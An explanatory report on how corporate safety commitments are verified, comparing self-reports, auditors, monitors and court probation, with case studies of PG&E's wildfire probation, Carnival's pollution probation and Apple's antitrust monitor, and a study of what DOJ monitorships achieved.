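# Independent monitors and self-reporting for verifying corporate commitments to safety

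## What is being checked, and by whom, when a company promises safety?

A safety commitment is a company's promise about how it will handle something dangerous, whether the company volunteered it or a law or court imposed it. For example, an airline promises to inspect its engines, and an AI developer promises to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Verification means establishing whether the company kept the commitment, using evidence the company does not control. Governments and companies use a handful of arrangements for this, which differ mainly in who picks the checker, who pays, who reads the findings and who can act on them.

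Suppose a chemical plant promises to test a safety valve every month. The valve opens if the pressure inside a reactor climbs too high, and if it sticks, the reactor can burst. At the end of the year, the plant sends its regulator a one-page statement reporting twelve tests and twelve passes.

### Three questions that people run together

When a plant promises to test a reactor valve every month, there are three things to check: whether it did the tests (conduct), whether it reported them accurately (truthfulness), and whether monthly tests of that valve would keep the reactor from bursting (adequacy). A plant can pass on one and fail on another. A plant that missed March and reported eleven tests broke its promise but told the truth. If the technician did every test but filled in the log in December, guessing at the pressures, the plant kept its promise but filed a partly false record. A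 plant can also do all twelve tests and record them honestly, but have a valve too small for the reactor.

A checker's favourable verdict covers only the question the checker was asked. Under the European Union's carbon market, for instance, each regulated site hires a private firm to check whether its annual emissions report is free of "material" misstatement. McAllister (2012) explained in *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* that an error did not count as material if it was below a threshold of two or five per cent, depending on the type of site. A clean opinion therefore meant that the reported figure was about right, but did not address whether the site emitted too much.

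American prosecutors ask broader questions when they assess a company's compliance programme, its internal rules and controls for obeying the law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) directs them to ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and with enough resources, and whether it works in practice. The first question concerns adequacy, and the other two mostly concern conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that train the most capable AI models, similarly distinguishes verifying a developer's claims about safety and security from evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards.

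Adequacy is the hardest of the three to check because it must be judged against a standard outside the promise itself. An engineer can check a pressure valve against an engineering code. Where no agreed standard exists, a checker can confirm only that the company kept the promises it chose to make, so a company can earn a perfect record by promising little.

### The information problem

The plant's own staff control nearly all the evidence of whether it is keeping its safety promise. They keep the log, employ the technician and decide who enters the site. They also benefit from a favorable finding, which spares them a fine or a shutdown. A regulator who reads the log off-site may be unable to tell whether it is honest or invented.

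The plant's record can be wrong even if nobody there sets out to deceive. A supervisor who suspects that someone skipped a test has little reason to find out for certain. A technician who has fallen behind may mark a test as done, intending to do it next week.

Online platforms raise the same difficulty as reactors. According to *Establishing Auditing Intermediaries to Verify Platform Data*, public debates about online content depend heavily on data from the platforms themselves, which are almost always based in another jurisdiction. Unless someone audits that data, legislators are basing their arguments on figures they cannot test.

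There are too few public officials to do all the checking. In 2006, for example, McAllister reports that the Food and Drug Administration inspected 115,000 of 9.1 million food shipments imported into the United States, a little over one per cent, and sent 20,000 samples to a laboratory. She argued for requiring regulated companies to hire private auditors to fill the gap, provided that agencies set strict rules for those auditors and enforce them. This would increase the number of people checking, but each company would be paying the auditor who judges it.

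### Five parts of any check

Accounting offers the closest model of what a check needs. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists five elements of an "assurance engagement", an accountant's formal check on a subject for which someone else is responsible. These are three parties, a subject that can be examined, criteria to judge it by, enough evidence of the right kind, and a written conclusion. According to ICAEW's *Three-party relationship*, the parties are typically the organisation responsible for the subject, the practitioner who examines it, and the users of the result.

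For safety promises, it helps to use a slightly different list from the accountants': a testable claim, evidence, a checker, an audience and a consequence. Theirs ends with the report, but what happens after the report matters too much to leave out when the promise concerns a reactor.

The plant's claim is fairly good, since it names an object, an action and an interval. It still needs to specify which valve, what counts as a test (lifting the valve under pressure, or just looking at it) and what reading counts as a pass. ICAEW's *The five elements* calls for a subject matter that is identifiable and that a practitioner can measure consistently against the criteria. If the plant had promised "the highest standards of valve safety", no log or inspection could have proved it wrong, because there would have been nothing specific to test.

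The log is limited evidence because plant staff wrote it. A checker who has only the log can confirm that it contains twelve entries, but not that they are accurate. Stronger evidence comes from sources the staff cannot easily alter, such as a sealed recorder that timestamps each pressure reading, or a test witnessed by an unannounced visitor.

Someone then has to check the recorder's data, which would otherwise go unread until after an explosion. The checker must be competent enough to recognise a sticking valve on the trace and independent enough to report it without being penalised. The plant's own valve engineer may have the competence but not the independence, while a retired prosecutor with no ties to the plant may not know what to look for. Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, writes in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance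 Reform* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that appointments of corporate monitors lean heavily towards lawyers and former prosecutors, even where the failure was one of engineering or finance.

Suppose the engineer is competent and independent, and finds that nobody tested the valve in March. If her report goes only to the plant manager, who told the technician to skip the test, her work changes nothing. The finding has to reach someone outside the company who cares about it and can act on it, such as the regulator, the insurer or the people who live downwind.

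The last part is a consequence. If the regulator learns about March but can neither fine the plant nor stop the reactor, it costs the plant less to skip April's test. A legal power to punish may do little better if it is rarely used. McAllister cites press reporting on American water pollution which found that fewer than three per cent of violations led to a fine or other sanction. Consequences can also come from outside the law, as when an insurer withdraws cover. For a purely voluntary promise, bad publicity may be the only consequence.

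### The arrangements

A self-report is a company's statement about its own conduct, either published or sent to an authority. The plant's one-page statement is an example. Self-reports cost little and can reveal things no outsider would have found, but they remain unchecked unless someone else tests them. The law can penalise false ones. In US criminal settlements with the Justice Department's Criminal Division, company leaders must certify, under penalty of law, that they have put an effective compliance programme in place. Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, told prosecutors to ask what a monitor would add beyond such requirements. The certificate therefore partly substitutes for an outside check, although it is itself a self-report.

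A third-party auditor is an outside firm that checks whether a company meets a standard. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor. In the regulatory schemes McAllister describes, the government or a body it approves accredits the firms, and the company then hires one of them. The auditor gives an expert opinion, and the government keeps the power to punish.

Delegated staff are company employees whom a regulator has authorised to carry out checks on its behalf. At the chemical plant, a senior engineer would sign the valve's certificate on the regulator's authority while drawing a salary from the plant. She would know the equipment better than any visitor, but her manager would decide whether to promote her.

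A government inspector works for a public agency and has legal power to enter the site, examine it and start enforcement. The inspector has no obligation to the plant, but might visit only once in several years.

Monitors and corporate probation usually come after a company has got into legal trouble, and each rests on a legal instrument. Morford (2008), in *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*, an internal Justice Department memorandum, separates the criminal ones:

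- In a guilty plea, the company admits the crime in court and the court formally convicts it.
- In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but suspend them while the company meets agreed conditions.
- In a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors file no charges, and the parties keep the agreement themselves instead of lodging it with a court.

Consent orders are used mostly in civil and regulatory law. The company agrees to terms, often without admitting fault, and a court or agency makes them binding.

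A monitor is an outside person or firm appointed under a court order or settlement to check a company's compliance for a fixed period. Under Morford's memorandum, the monitor is independent of both the company and the government. The monitor assesses whether the company is keeping to the terms meant to prevent a repeat offence, and does not investigate past misconduct. The company may reject a monitor's recommendation, but the government should then be told of the refusal and the reasons for it. If the monitor finds new misconduct, a danger to public health or safety weighs in favour of reporting it directly to the government without telling the company.

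How a monitor is chosen affects its independence. Under Galeotti's memorandum, the company proposes three to five candidates and says which it prefers. Prosecutors interview them all, can ask for other names, and recommend one to a standing committee inside the department. The company pays the monitor, within a cap on hourly rates and a budget that prosecutors approve. It must also certify that it will not employ the monitor for at least two years afterwards, up from the one year Morford had asked for.

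Corporate probation is a criminal sentence under which a convicted company, such as the Californian utility PG&E, operates for a set term on conditions supervised by a judge. For a felony, the term is one to five years, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), and the company must not commit another crime in that time. The judge may also order regular progress reports, unannounced examinations of books and records, and questioning of employees who know the facts, with the company paying for any experts the court engages. Read literally, the examination clause covers a valve log but not the valve itself, though a judge may add other conditions reasonably related to the offence. If the company breaks a condition, the judge can lengthen the term, tighten the conditions, or revoke probation and resentence the company.

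Courts often sentence companies to probation, but the typical company on probation is small. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal year 2025, of which 101 had pleaded guilty. Judges put 84 on probation and ordered a compliance programme for 18. About two thirds of the sentenced organisations had fewer than 50 employees.

Many larger cases never reach sentencing, and recent American policy makes sentencing even less likely. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases* (March 2026) sets out a policy that applies to all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that discloses its own misconduct, cooperates and puts things right, unless there are certain aggravating circumstances. A company that falls just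 short, for instance because its good-faith report did not meet the definition of voluntary disclosure, generally receives a non-prosecution agreement of under three years with no monitor, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

The table gives the usual position for each arrangement. The rows for monitors and probation follow American criminal practice, and individual schemes vary.

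| Arrangement | Who appoints the checker | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Nobody; the company writes it | The company | The authority that receives it, or the public if the company publishes | A regulator or prosecutor, where the law requires the report or forbids false statements |
| Third-party auditor | The company, often from an accredited list | The company | The company, and the regulator where a scheme requires it | The regulator |
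| Delegated staff | The company nominates; the regulator authorises | The company | Company managers and the regulator | The regulator |
| Government inspector | A public agency | Taxpayers, sometimes through fees on industry | The agency, and the public as far as disclosure law allows | The agency, or a court at its request |
| Monitor | The company proposes; prosecutors choose | The company | The company and prosecutors, seldom the public | Prosecutors, by extending the monitor's term or pursuing the charges |
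| Corporate probation | The judge, who may engage experts | The company pays the experts | The judge, the probation officer and often the regulator | The judge |

The company pays, at least in part, in every row except the inspector's, so who pays is a poor guide to whether an arrangement is reliable. It matters more whether the company can also choose the checker, drop it, or offer it work later. The rules on monitors are meant to limit those powers.

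Auditors, delegated staff and monitors also cannot punish anyone, so their findings matter only if they reach someone who can, usually an official. The public sees much less. Morford's memorandum provides for written reports to the government and the company, and Martinez observes that monitors' reports often stay out of public view. A reactor could be monitored for three years without the plant's neighbours learning what the monitor found.

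AI developers have begun to use embedded evaluators, which do not fit neatly into any of these rows. An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff work inside the company with access to non-public systems, records or employees. When the company admits the evaluator by choice, the terms of the invitation determine who sees the findings, and any power to punish the company has to come from elsewhere.

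## What does court-supervised probation do to a company?

Corporate probation backs an outside monitor with a judge's authority. The judge can order a company to do something, send the monitor to check whether it did, and change the order during the sentence. One of the fullest records of this comes from Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas and electricity across northern California and was on federal probation from January 2017 to January 2022. During those years, its monitor found real improvement in its gas network, but its power lines started fires that killed more than a hundred people.

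### How the sentence works

"A corporation cannot be imprisoned," Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Order Modifying Conditions of Probation* (2020). A judge can therefore only fine a convicted company, up to a statutory cap, order it to pay victims, and place it on probation. A judge can sentence the company's managers only if prosecutors charge and convict them separately.

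A court has less leverage over a company on probation than over a person, because a company cannot be imprisoned for breaking a condition. It risks only another fine, stricter conditions or resentencing to one of the same few penalties.

During probation, the company reports to a probation officer who works for the court, including on any further trouble with the law. If the judge has appointed a monitor, the monitor does the technical checking and reports its findings. The judge holds hearings at which prosecutors and the company's lawyers argue over those findings. A judge who wants to add a condition can propose it in an order to show cause and ask both sides why the court should not adopt it.

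If the company seems to have broken a condition of its probation, the court receives a charge on a Form 12. The company admits or denies the charge, and the judge may hear evidence before deciding how to respond. The court can also enforce the duty to report. In January 2019, according to Courthouse News, Judge Alsup found that PG&E had violated its probation by not telling its probation officer about a prosecution and settlement over a 150-acre fire.

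The U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States' Status Report* (2022) describes two rules that make the five-year limit on felony probation hard to get around. A judge may extend probation only if the original term was shorter than the maximum, and multiple terms run at the same time instead of one after another. A judge who imposes the full five years at the start, as PG&E's did, therefore has no obvious way to add more.

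### From a gas pipeline to the power lines

On 9 September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people, injuring 58 and destroying 38 homes. In August 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of five felony violations of pipeline safety rules and one felony count of obstructing the accident investigation. In January 2017 Judge Thelton Henderson gave the company the largest fine and longest probation the law allowed, and ordered it to hire a monitor. PG&E hired Mark Filip, a former federal judge and deputy attorney general. Judge William Alsup took over the case when Henderson retired.

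Filip's original task was based on the crime and did not cover wildfires. He was to check fifteen technical requirements for gas pipelines, the company's compliance and ethics programme, and its general efforts to become safer.

In October 2017 fires swept the wine country north of San Francisco. CAL FIRE, the state's fire agency, attributed 17 of the 21 major fires to PG&E, and those 17 killed 22 people. The company, prosecutors and Filip, the monitor, agreed that he should also examine the electricity network. In November 2018 a worn metal hook on a transmission tower snapped and dropped a live line, starting the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise. PG&E later pleaded guilty in state court to 84 counts of manslaughter, for which the plea agreement set a fine of $3.5 million.

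In the court's *Order to Show Cause* (2019), Alsup first proposed that PG&E re-inspect its whole grid before that summer's fire season and remove every tree or branch that could hit a line in high wind. An engineer would certify under oath how much wind each segment could safely take. PG&E would have to switch off any segment not rated safe for the wind then blowing, regardless of the effect on customers or profits. The stated aim was for PG&E to cause no fires that season.

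PG&E said the January proposals could cost upwards of $150 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Tells PG&E to Hold Dividends to Pay to Help Reduce Wildfire* (2019). The conditions Alsup adopted in April were modest by comparison:

- PG&E had to obey the existing laws on keeping trees away from power lines, and to meet the targets in its own wildfire plan, which state regulators approve.
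- It had to keep accurate, verifiable records of its tree work and report progress to the monitor every month.
- The monitor's team would make regular unannounced inspections in the field and question employees and contractors.
- PG&E had to commit enough money and staff to the work, and could pay no dividends until it complied with the tree-clearance rules.

In May, Alsup also ordered directors and senior executives to visit Paradise and San Bruno and meet victims. He made a board committee responsible for tracking progress.

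### What the field checks found

Filip's teams, each made up of an arborist and a lawyer, inspected stretches of line where PG&E's contractors had carried out "enhanced" tree clearance, an extra programme for areas of high fire danger that was stricter than the routine yearly trim. By late July 2019 the teams had covered about 71 miles and found 3,280 potentially dangerous trees that the contractors had missed, according to KQED's *PG&E 'Falling Short' in Removing Hazardous Trees Near Power Lines*.

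PG&E had its own reviewers to catch what its tree crews missed. The monitor found 127 problems with trees those reviewers had already examined, as Courthouse News reported in *Federal Monitor Finds Serious Flaws in PG&E's Wildfire Prevention Work*. PG&E also told him that it had given contractors clearer guidance by 1 April, but his team found little improvement in work done after that date and concluded that the retraining had been ineffective.

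The monitor's team also found errors in PG&E's records. On 12 July it found a tree within inches of a live wire, with leaves singed from touching it. PG&E had listed the tree for work in November 2018, and a contractor had reported the job finished in February 2019, but nobody had done it. Over the year, the monitor found ten trees that PG&E's records wrongly listed as dealt with, all of which a compliance check based on the database would have missed.

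Inspections of the steel transmission towers had a different weakness, in that inspectors visited the towers but missed serious faults. Contractors climbed towers on the Camp Fire line only days before the fire and reported no worn hooks. Inspectors who returned after the fire found 32 hooks that needed immediate replacement. In 2019 PG&E inspected another tower by climbing it, flying a drone past it and viewing it through binoculars, but all three inspections missed a faulty cable that Alsup believed had started the Kincade Fire that autumn. Alsup called the inspection reports "a mere courtroom prop". They may have been honest about the visits yet useless as evidence of the towers' condition.

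To remedy this, the judge ordered PG&E in April 2020 to employ its own tree inspectors to check the contractors' work. An August order set the number at about thirty, and PG&E exceeded that requirement.

The monitor's later results are in his final report, which Alsup attached to the court's *Request for Critiques* (2021). They did not all move in the same direction:

| What the monitor measured | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
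|---|---|---|---|
| Trees up to standard after enhanced clearance | 98.6% (autumn) | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| Poles and similar structures where PG&E's inspectors had missed a physical problem | 12% | 48% (only 94 checked) | 27% |
| Enhanced tree work done on the riskiest tenth of the network | 18.6% | 6.3% | over 80% |

PG&E's network is so large that even a low failure rate leaves many dangerous trees. Filip estimated that the company had still missed about 60,000 in its high-threat areas in 2021, counting routine and enhanced work together. He doubted that a maker of car brakes would accept a 1.5 per cent failure rate. The summer of 2019 is also a poor baseline, because PG&E changed both the training and the scope of the enhanced work that September. Some of the later improvement may reflect the change in scope.

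The bottom row concerns PG&E's failure to prioritise the most dangerous areas, which a count of missed trees would not have revealed. The company was meeting its mileage target, but mostly in places where its own models predicted less danger. Filip raised this with the company and the court in October 2020. That autumn a new chief risk officer set up a committee to direct the work towards the most dangerous areas, and the share of work done there rose within a year.

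Filip found the same gap across the wildfire plan. PG&E's equipment kept starting deadly fires even though the company largely met its numerical targets. It never met all its inspection commitments. The targets had also become easier to meet. PG&E had expected to give at least 2,450 miles of line a year the enhanced treatment, then cut the goal to 1,800 with the state's approval. It met its goal for strengthening the network in 2019 and 2020 only by counting lines rebuilt after wildfires. By making the plan a condition of probation, the court had partly adopted a standard that PG&E wrote.

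### The closing count

Judge Alsup assessed PG&E's probation six days before it ended, in the court's *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022). He wrote that while on probation PG&E had set at least 31 wildfires, burned nearly 1.5 million acres and 23,956 structures, and killed 113 people. He acknowledged that the effort to rehabilitate the company had failed and called PG&E "a continuing menace to California".

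The number of deaths needs a small correction because the monitor's list of wildfire victims, which also comes to 113, includes two people who died in a 2015 fire, before probation began. KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'* put the toll during probation at 111.

Public interest groups had urged prosecutors to seek a longer probation. PG&E was then facing a Form 12 charge over the Kincade Fire and the 2020 Zogg Fire, which killed four people. At a hearing that January, Alsup told prosecutors he would give a motion to extend probation "serious consideration", KQED reported. Prosecutors had told him in 2019 that the law on a new term beyond five years appeared unsettled.

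Federal prosecutors declined to ask for an extension of PG&E's probation. In a status report, they acknowledged that no binding precedent settled the matter, but argued that the company had already served the maximum and would presumably get credit for those years in any new sentence. They also recommended cancelling the hearing on the alleged violations, since county prosecutors were pursuing the same fires in state courts, where more penalties were available. Catherine Sandoval, a law professor and former state utilities commissioner, told KQED that refusing even to hold the hearing showed too little respect for the law. Alsup would not extend the probation without a motion, and it expired.

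### The case that probation worked

On the gas side of the company, by contrast, Filip found sustained and substantial improvement. PG&E pressure-tested 540 miles of pipeline in 2017 and 2018 (500 were required) and modified 397 miles to take internal inspection tools (about 300 were required). His team attended several tests and independently recalculated the fatigue life of eleven pipeline segments. No gas pipeline explosion killed or injured a customer between the San Bruno explosion and his final report.

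Probation was not the only cause of these reforms, because some began before the monitor arrived. A few changes can be traced to him more directly. In 2020 he noticed that gas pressure was exceeding safe limits more often than PG&E's targets allowed, and that the company did not plan to finish changing its training until the following spring. He raised this with senior managers, who sped up the work. The number of large pressure incidents fell in 2021.

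In its *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021), PG&E credited its dialogue with the court for "numerous concrete actions" that had made its system safer, and it thanked the monitor. A company has reason to be gracious to the judge supervising it, but PG&E's power shutoffs support the claim. Judge Alsup had suggested that PG&E switch off risky lines before windstorms. PG&E resisted, he chose to urge the measure instead of ordering it, and the company then adopted it voluntarily.

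PG&E cut power eight times in 2019. Crews later found 365 fallen trees and branches on the shut-off lines, and PG&E judged that 291 of them would probably have caused sparks. That year, no fire started by the company's lower-voltage distribution lines, which run among the trees, killed anyone or burned a home.

PG&E also argued that the fire danger had grown faster than anyone could trim trees. Officially designated high-threat areas covered about 15 per cent of its territory in 2012 and more than half by 2021. It said it had spent about $12 billion on wildfire safety over five years. Alsup accepted that drought and a warmer climate had made the fires worse, but considered this a reason to clear trees sooner. No comparison utility went through the same years without court supervision, so nobody can say how many fires PG&E would have caused without probation.

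### What failed: detection, compulsion or time?

Detection was the part of probation that failed least. Once the monitor's teams began unannounced field inspections, they needed only weeks to establish that PG&E's tree records were unreliable. But those inspections did not start until the summer of 2019, more than two years into the sentence, because probation had first focused on the offence PG&E had been convicted of. Checking a sample of a few hundred miles can show that a programme leaves dangerous trees standing, but even better inspectors would not find the tree that later falls on a line outside the sample.

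Alsup had broad legal authority to change the conditions of PG&E's probation, but in practice he backed away from the most demanding ones he considered. He never ordered the power shutoffs, so PG&E was free to loosen its own criteria for them after customers complained about outages. In Alsup's account, that choice led to the Zogg Fire, which started when a tree fell on a line that was still live. He also later regretted requiring only about thirty in-house inspectors.

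The judge's caution is understandable. Millions of people depended on PG&E for electricity, so he could hardly shut it down, and any fine might have taken money from tree work. State agencies also had their own authority over the grid, and PG&E was in bankruptcy for part of its probation.

Turnover made it even harder for the court to compel PG&E to act, because the people who gave the judge assurances kept leaving while the company remained the defendant. PG&E had five chief executives and at least 45 directors during the monitor's four and a half years.

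Five years of supervision was too short to clear PG&E's tree backlog, especially since the first two focused mostly on gas. In 2020 Alsup estimated that clearing it would take close to a decade even if PG&E did everything right, and when the supervision ended he estimated at least seven more years.

But the backlog does not explain everything. In late July 2021, during the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres, PG&E changed the settings on some of its equipment so that power would cut out faster when something touched a line. Alsup described the change as the turn of a knob and concluded that it would have prevented the fire. PG&E reported about 80 per cent fewer ignitions on the affected circuits than the average for the previous three years. That figure is self-reported and covers only a few months, so it deserves some caution. Still, the measure was quick to introduce, and neither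 the judge nor the monitor had made PG&E adopt it.

Probation was better at making PG&E carry out known repairs than at working out which repairs were needed. The court began its oversight of the gas pipelines with fifteen specific requirements, many drawn from the work of accident investigators and state regulators after the San Bruno explosion. For the power lines, it had a tree-clearance law, a plan PG&E had drafted, and whatever the judge and monitor could work out as the fires continued.

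### The supervision that followed

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's utilities, had prepared for the end of probation. In May 2020, when it approved PG&E's plan for leaving bankruptcy, it required shareholders to pay for a successor to the federal monitor. That successor, the consultancy Filsinger Energy Partners, signed its contract with PG&E on 27 January 2022, two days after probation ended.

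The new monitor serves for five years and reports every six months to the CPUC and the public. No criminal sentence backs its work, but the CPUC can impose penalties much larger than PG&E's criminal fine for the Camp Fire. It penalized the company $125 million over the Kincade Fire and $150 million over the Zogg Fire. In its third report, the monitor found far fewer ignitions on days of high fire danger, but continuing problems with the quality and consistency of tree work. It judged the faster power cut-offs a more efficient way to reduce fire risk than enhanced clearance.

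Six days after probation ended, another state agency, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, gave PG&E a safety certificate. Dalton explained in *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* that the company had met the statutory requirements, but that the certificate did not mean it had taken every possible step to prevent fires. The agency later found that PG&E had failed to meet two objectives in its 2021 plan: reducing the potential for ignitions and the spread of wildfire.

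### Carnival: preparing the ships before the auditor arrives

Carnival, the cruise company, knew when auditors were due on many of its ships and used the notice to prepare, whereas PG&E did not know where the monitor's teams would go.

In December 2016 the Justice Department announced that Carnival's subsidiary Princess Cruise Lines would plead guilty to seven felonies and pay $40 million, the largest criminal penalty at the time for deliberate pollution from ships. Engineers on the *Caribbean Princess* had used a bypass pipe to dump oily waste into the sea and covered it up. The authorities found out when a newly hired engineer reported the pipe as the ship reached England in 2013. In April 2017 a federal court in Miami put Princess on probation for five years. The terms also covered ships across Carnival's other cruise lines, and required a third-party auditor to inspect the ships and a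 court-appointed monitor to report on the whole programme.

Two years later, after hearing from the monitor, Judge Patricia Seitz threatened to bar Carnival's ships from American ports and summoned its chairman and chief executive to court. In June 2019 the company admitted six violations of probation and accepted a further $20 million penalty and extra audits. According to the Justice Department, Carnival had sent undisclosed teams to ships before the court-ordered inspections to fix problems the auditors might otherwise have found. Employees had falsified environmental training records. One ship, the *Carnival Elation*, had discharged plastic in Bahamian waters and failed to record it accurately.

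The advance teams did the most damage to the court's supervision. Fixing a faulty pump before an audit is good for that ship, but auditors inspect a few ships to judge the rest of the fleet. If those few have had special treatment, even an accurate audit of them gives a misleading picture of the others. PG&E's monitor largely avoided this problem by arriving unannounced and checking work that contractors had already declared finished.

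Princess admitted another violation in January 2022, three months before its probation was due to end. The probation terms required an internal investigations office that could work independently of management, but the Justice Department said Princess had failed to establish and maintain one. According to the department, investigators could not set the scope of their own inquiries, and managers had influenced and delayed their draft reports. The court fined Princess another $1 million and ordered it to make the office independent.

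## Do monitors appointed under a settlement change how a company behaves?

PG&E and Carnival's subsidiary Princess had criminal convictions, so a judge could read the monitor's findings and act on them. Large companies more often settle with prosecutors before any conviction, through a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, and the monitor then answers to the prosecutors. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023), the most thorough study of these monitors so far, reports that such agreements resolve about 13 per cent of federal corporate cases but more than half of those against publicly listed companies. It found that while a monitor was in place, companies had roughly a fifth fewer recorded violations than comparable companies without one, but it found no reliable difference after the monitor left.

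### From selection to the final certificate

Before 2008 the Justice Department had no general guidelines for choosing a monitor. *Reimagining Corporate Monitorships*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Indiana University professor Todd Haugh and compliance adviser Hui Chen, describes what went wrong with an appointment at Zimmer, a maker of replacement joints. Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, was investigating Zimmer for paying kickbacks to doctors. He gave the monitorship to a firm headed by John Ashcroft, the former attorney general, under whom he had served. Nobody else bid for the work, and no judge reviewed whether Ashcroft's firm knew how to monitor a health-care company. The firm billed Zimmer $7.5 million in the first five months, and the total came to between $28 million and $52 million. Each payment request had a single line for services rendered.

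Congress held a hearing on the matter in March 2008, and members proposed two bills to regulate monitors. The department responded with the Morford memorandum, which Ford and Hess describe as an attempt to head off legislation. Their early study, *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?*, is based on interviews with monitors, regulators and consultants.

Today several officials must approve a monitor. Under the May 2025 memorandum by Galeotti, the company names its candidates after signing the agreement, and the candidates certify that they have no stake in the company and have not worked for it in the previous two years. If the company stalls, prosecutors can propose their own candidates. The selection committee includes an ethics official, the head of the Criminal Division cannot choose or veto a monitor alone, and the deputy attorney general's office must approve the choice.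 These steps make it hard for one prosecutor to reward a former boss. They do less to limit the company's influence, since the company normally draws up the shortlist. Haugh and Chen prefer open applications. A proposed plea agreement with Boeing would have allowed them, but a judge rejected the agreement.

The monitor then writes a work plan and submits a budget for the whole job, including team size and expected hours. Prosecutors must approve an updated estimate before each phase of the review, and the monitor cannot collect more than that estimate without their written permission. A monitor who discovers halfway through that the problem is larger than expected must persuade prosecutors to approve billing the company for the extra work.

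The settlement also typically requires the company to give the monitor access to its records, premises and staff, except for confidential communications with its lawyers. Of the 59 monitorships that Gallo and colleagues examined, 32 had a separate attachment defining the monitor's duties, the number of reports and the length of the term. The average monitorship lasted 31 months and required just under four reports.

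Monitors' powers vary widely. A 2005 agreement with the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, over securities fraud, let the monitor require any steps he believed necessary for the company to comply. He reported to the Justice Department every quarter, and senior managers could review his reports only after the department had. He also found antitrust violations unrelated to the original case, after which the company lost its chief executive and pleaded guilty to making false statements to the government. Managers at other companies had reason to consider that a monitor might find problems beyond the one he was hired to fix.

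Most monitors recommend changes instead of ordering them. Under the usual terms, a company that considers a recommendation unlawful, impractical or too expensive can propose another way to reach the same goal. If the company and the monitor cannot agree, prosecutors decide. Under the 2025 memorandum, the three parties must meet at least twice a year, partly to prevent "monitor overreach", and prosecutors should not assume that a company disputing a recommendation is taking compliance lightly. This process gives companies a fair chance to correct the monitor's mistakes, but also more opportunities to weaken sound recommendations.

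At the end of a foreign-bribery monitorship, the monitor usually certifies whether the compliance programme is reasonably designed and carried out to prevent and detect further bribery. The certificate covers only the programme, so an employee of a certified company could still pay a bribe. If the monitor finds the programme inadequate, only prosecutors can extend the agreement or revive the charges.

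### Apple's fight over access and fees

A company can dispute the monitor's role long before the final report. In July 2013 Denise Cote, a federal judge in Manhattan, found in a civil antitrust case that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices. Apple had gone to trial instead of settling, and Cote imposed a monitor by injunction. She chose Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to review Apple's antitrust policies and training for two years.

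Apple objected to Bromwich's hourly rate of $1,100 and the administrative fee he added. It also objected to his requests for early interviews with senior executives and directors, arguing that he should wait until it had finished rewriting its antitrust policies. Bromwich complained that Apple was denying him the access he needed. He gave his account in a sworn statement, which the government used against Apple. The company then argued that he had taken sides and asked Cote to remove him.

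Cote refused, and a federal appeals court let the monitorship continue in February 2014. The appeals court relied on a narrow reading of Bromwich's task, which the government had accepted. He could check whether Apple had adopted suitable policies and trained its staff in them, but could not investigate whether employees were obeying antitrust law. In October 2015 the Justice Department recommended letting the monitorship end on schedule. It said Apple had improved its compliance programme but had never cooperated well with Bromwich.

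The dispute shows why a monitor's access should be settled before the work starts. Bromwich wanted to talk to executives because their attitude to the law could matter more than a training manual. Apple had a legitimate interest in keeping a review of its policies from becoming an open-ended investigation that it had to pay for. A detailed work plan and an approved budget would have prevented some of the conflict, though probably not the disagreement about who should be interviewed.

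### What the best study measured

Gallo and colleagues collected 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that publicly listed companies made with the Justice Department between 2001 and 2019. Fifty-nine of the agreements required a monitor. The companies in the other 134 are a useful comparison group because they too had been caught, had promised reforms, and could be prosecuted if they broke the agreement. The agreements lasted about two and a half years in both groups.

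The researchers counted violations using Violation Tracker, the non-profit Good Jobs First's database of penalties from 47 federal agencies. They found 8,820 violations by these companies between 2000 and 2019, ranging from accounting fraud to unsafe workplaces. The average company had 46 and the median company had 20. They left out one coal company, Alpha Natural Resources, because it had 3,840 violations.

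They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which measures how each group's violations changed over time and compares the two changes. Fixed differences between the companies should cancel out, as should a nationwide rise in enforcement, since it should affect both groups. The remaining difference is an estimate of the monitor's effect, provided the two groups' violations would have changed in similar ways without monitors. They did change in similar ways before the agreements.

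The researchers repeated the comparison after making the groups more alike. In one version they matched companies on size, penalties, board independence and other traits. In another they gave more weight to the unmonitored companies that most resembled the monitored ones. They also paired companies whose agreements demanded similar reforms in similar words. The results were fairly consistent:

| Comparison group | Violations while the monitor was present | Violations after the monitor left |
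|---|---|---|
| All companies without monitors | 18–25% lower | No significant difference |
| Companies matched on selected traits | 23–25% lower | No significant difference |
| Companies weighted to resemble the monitored group | 25–32% lower | No significant difference |
| Companies with similarly worded agreements | 18–19% lower, with weaker statistical support | No significant difference |

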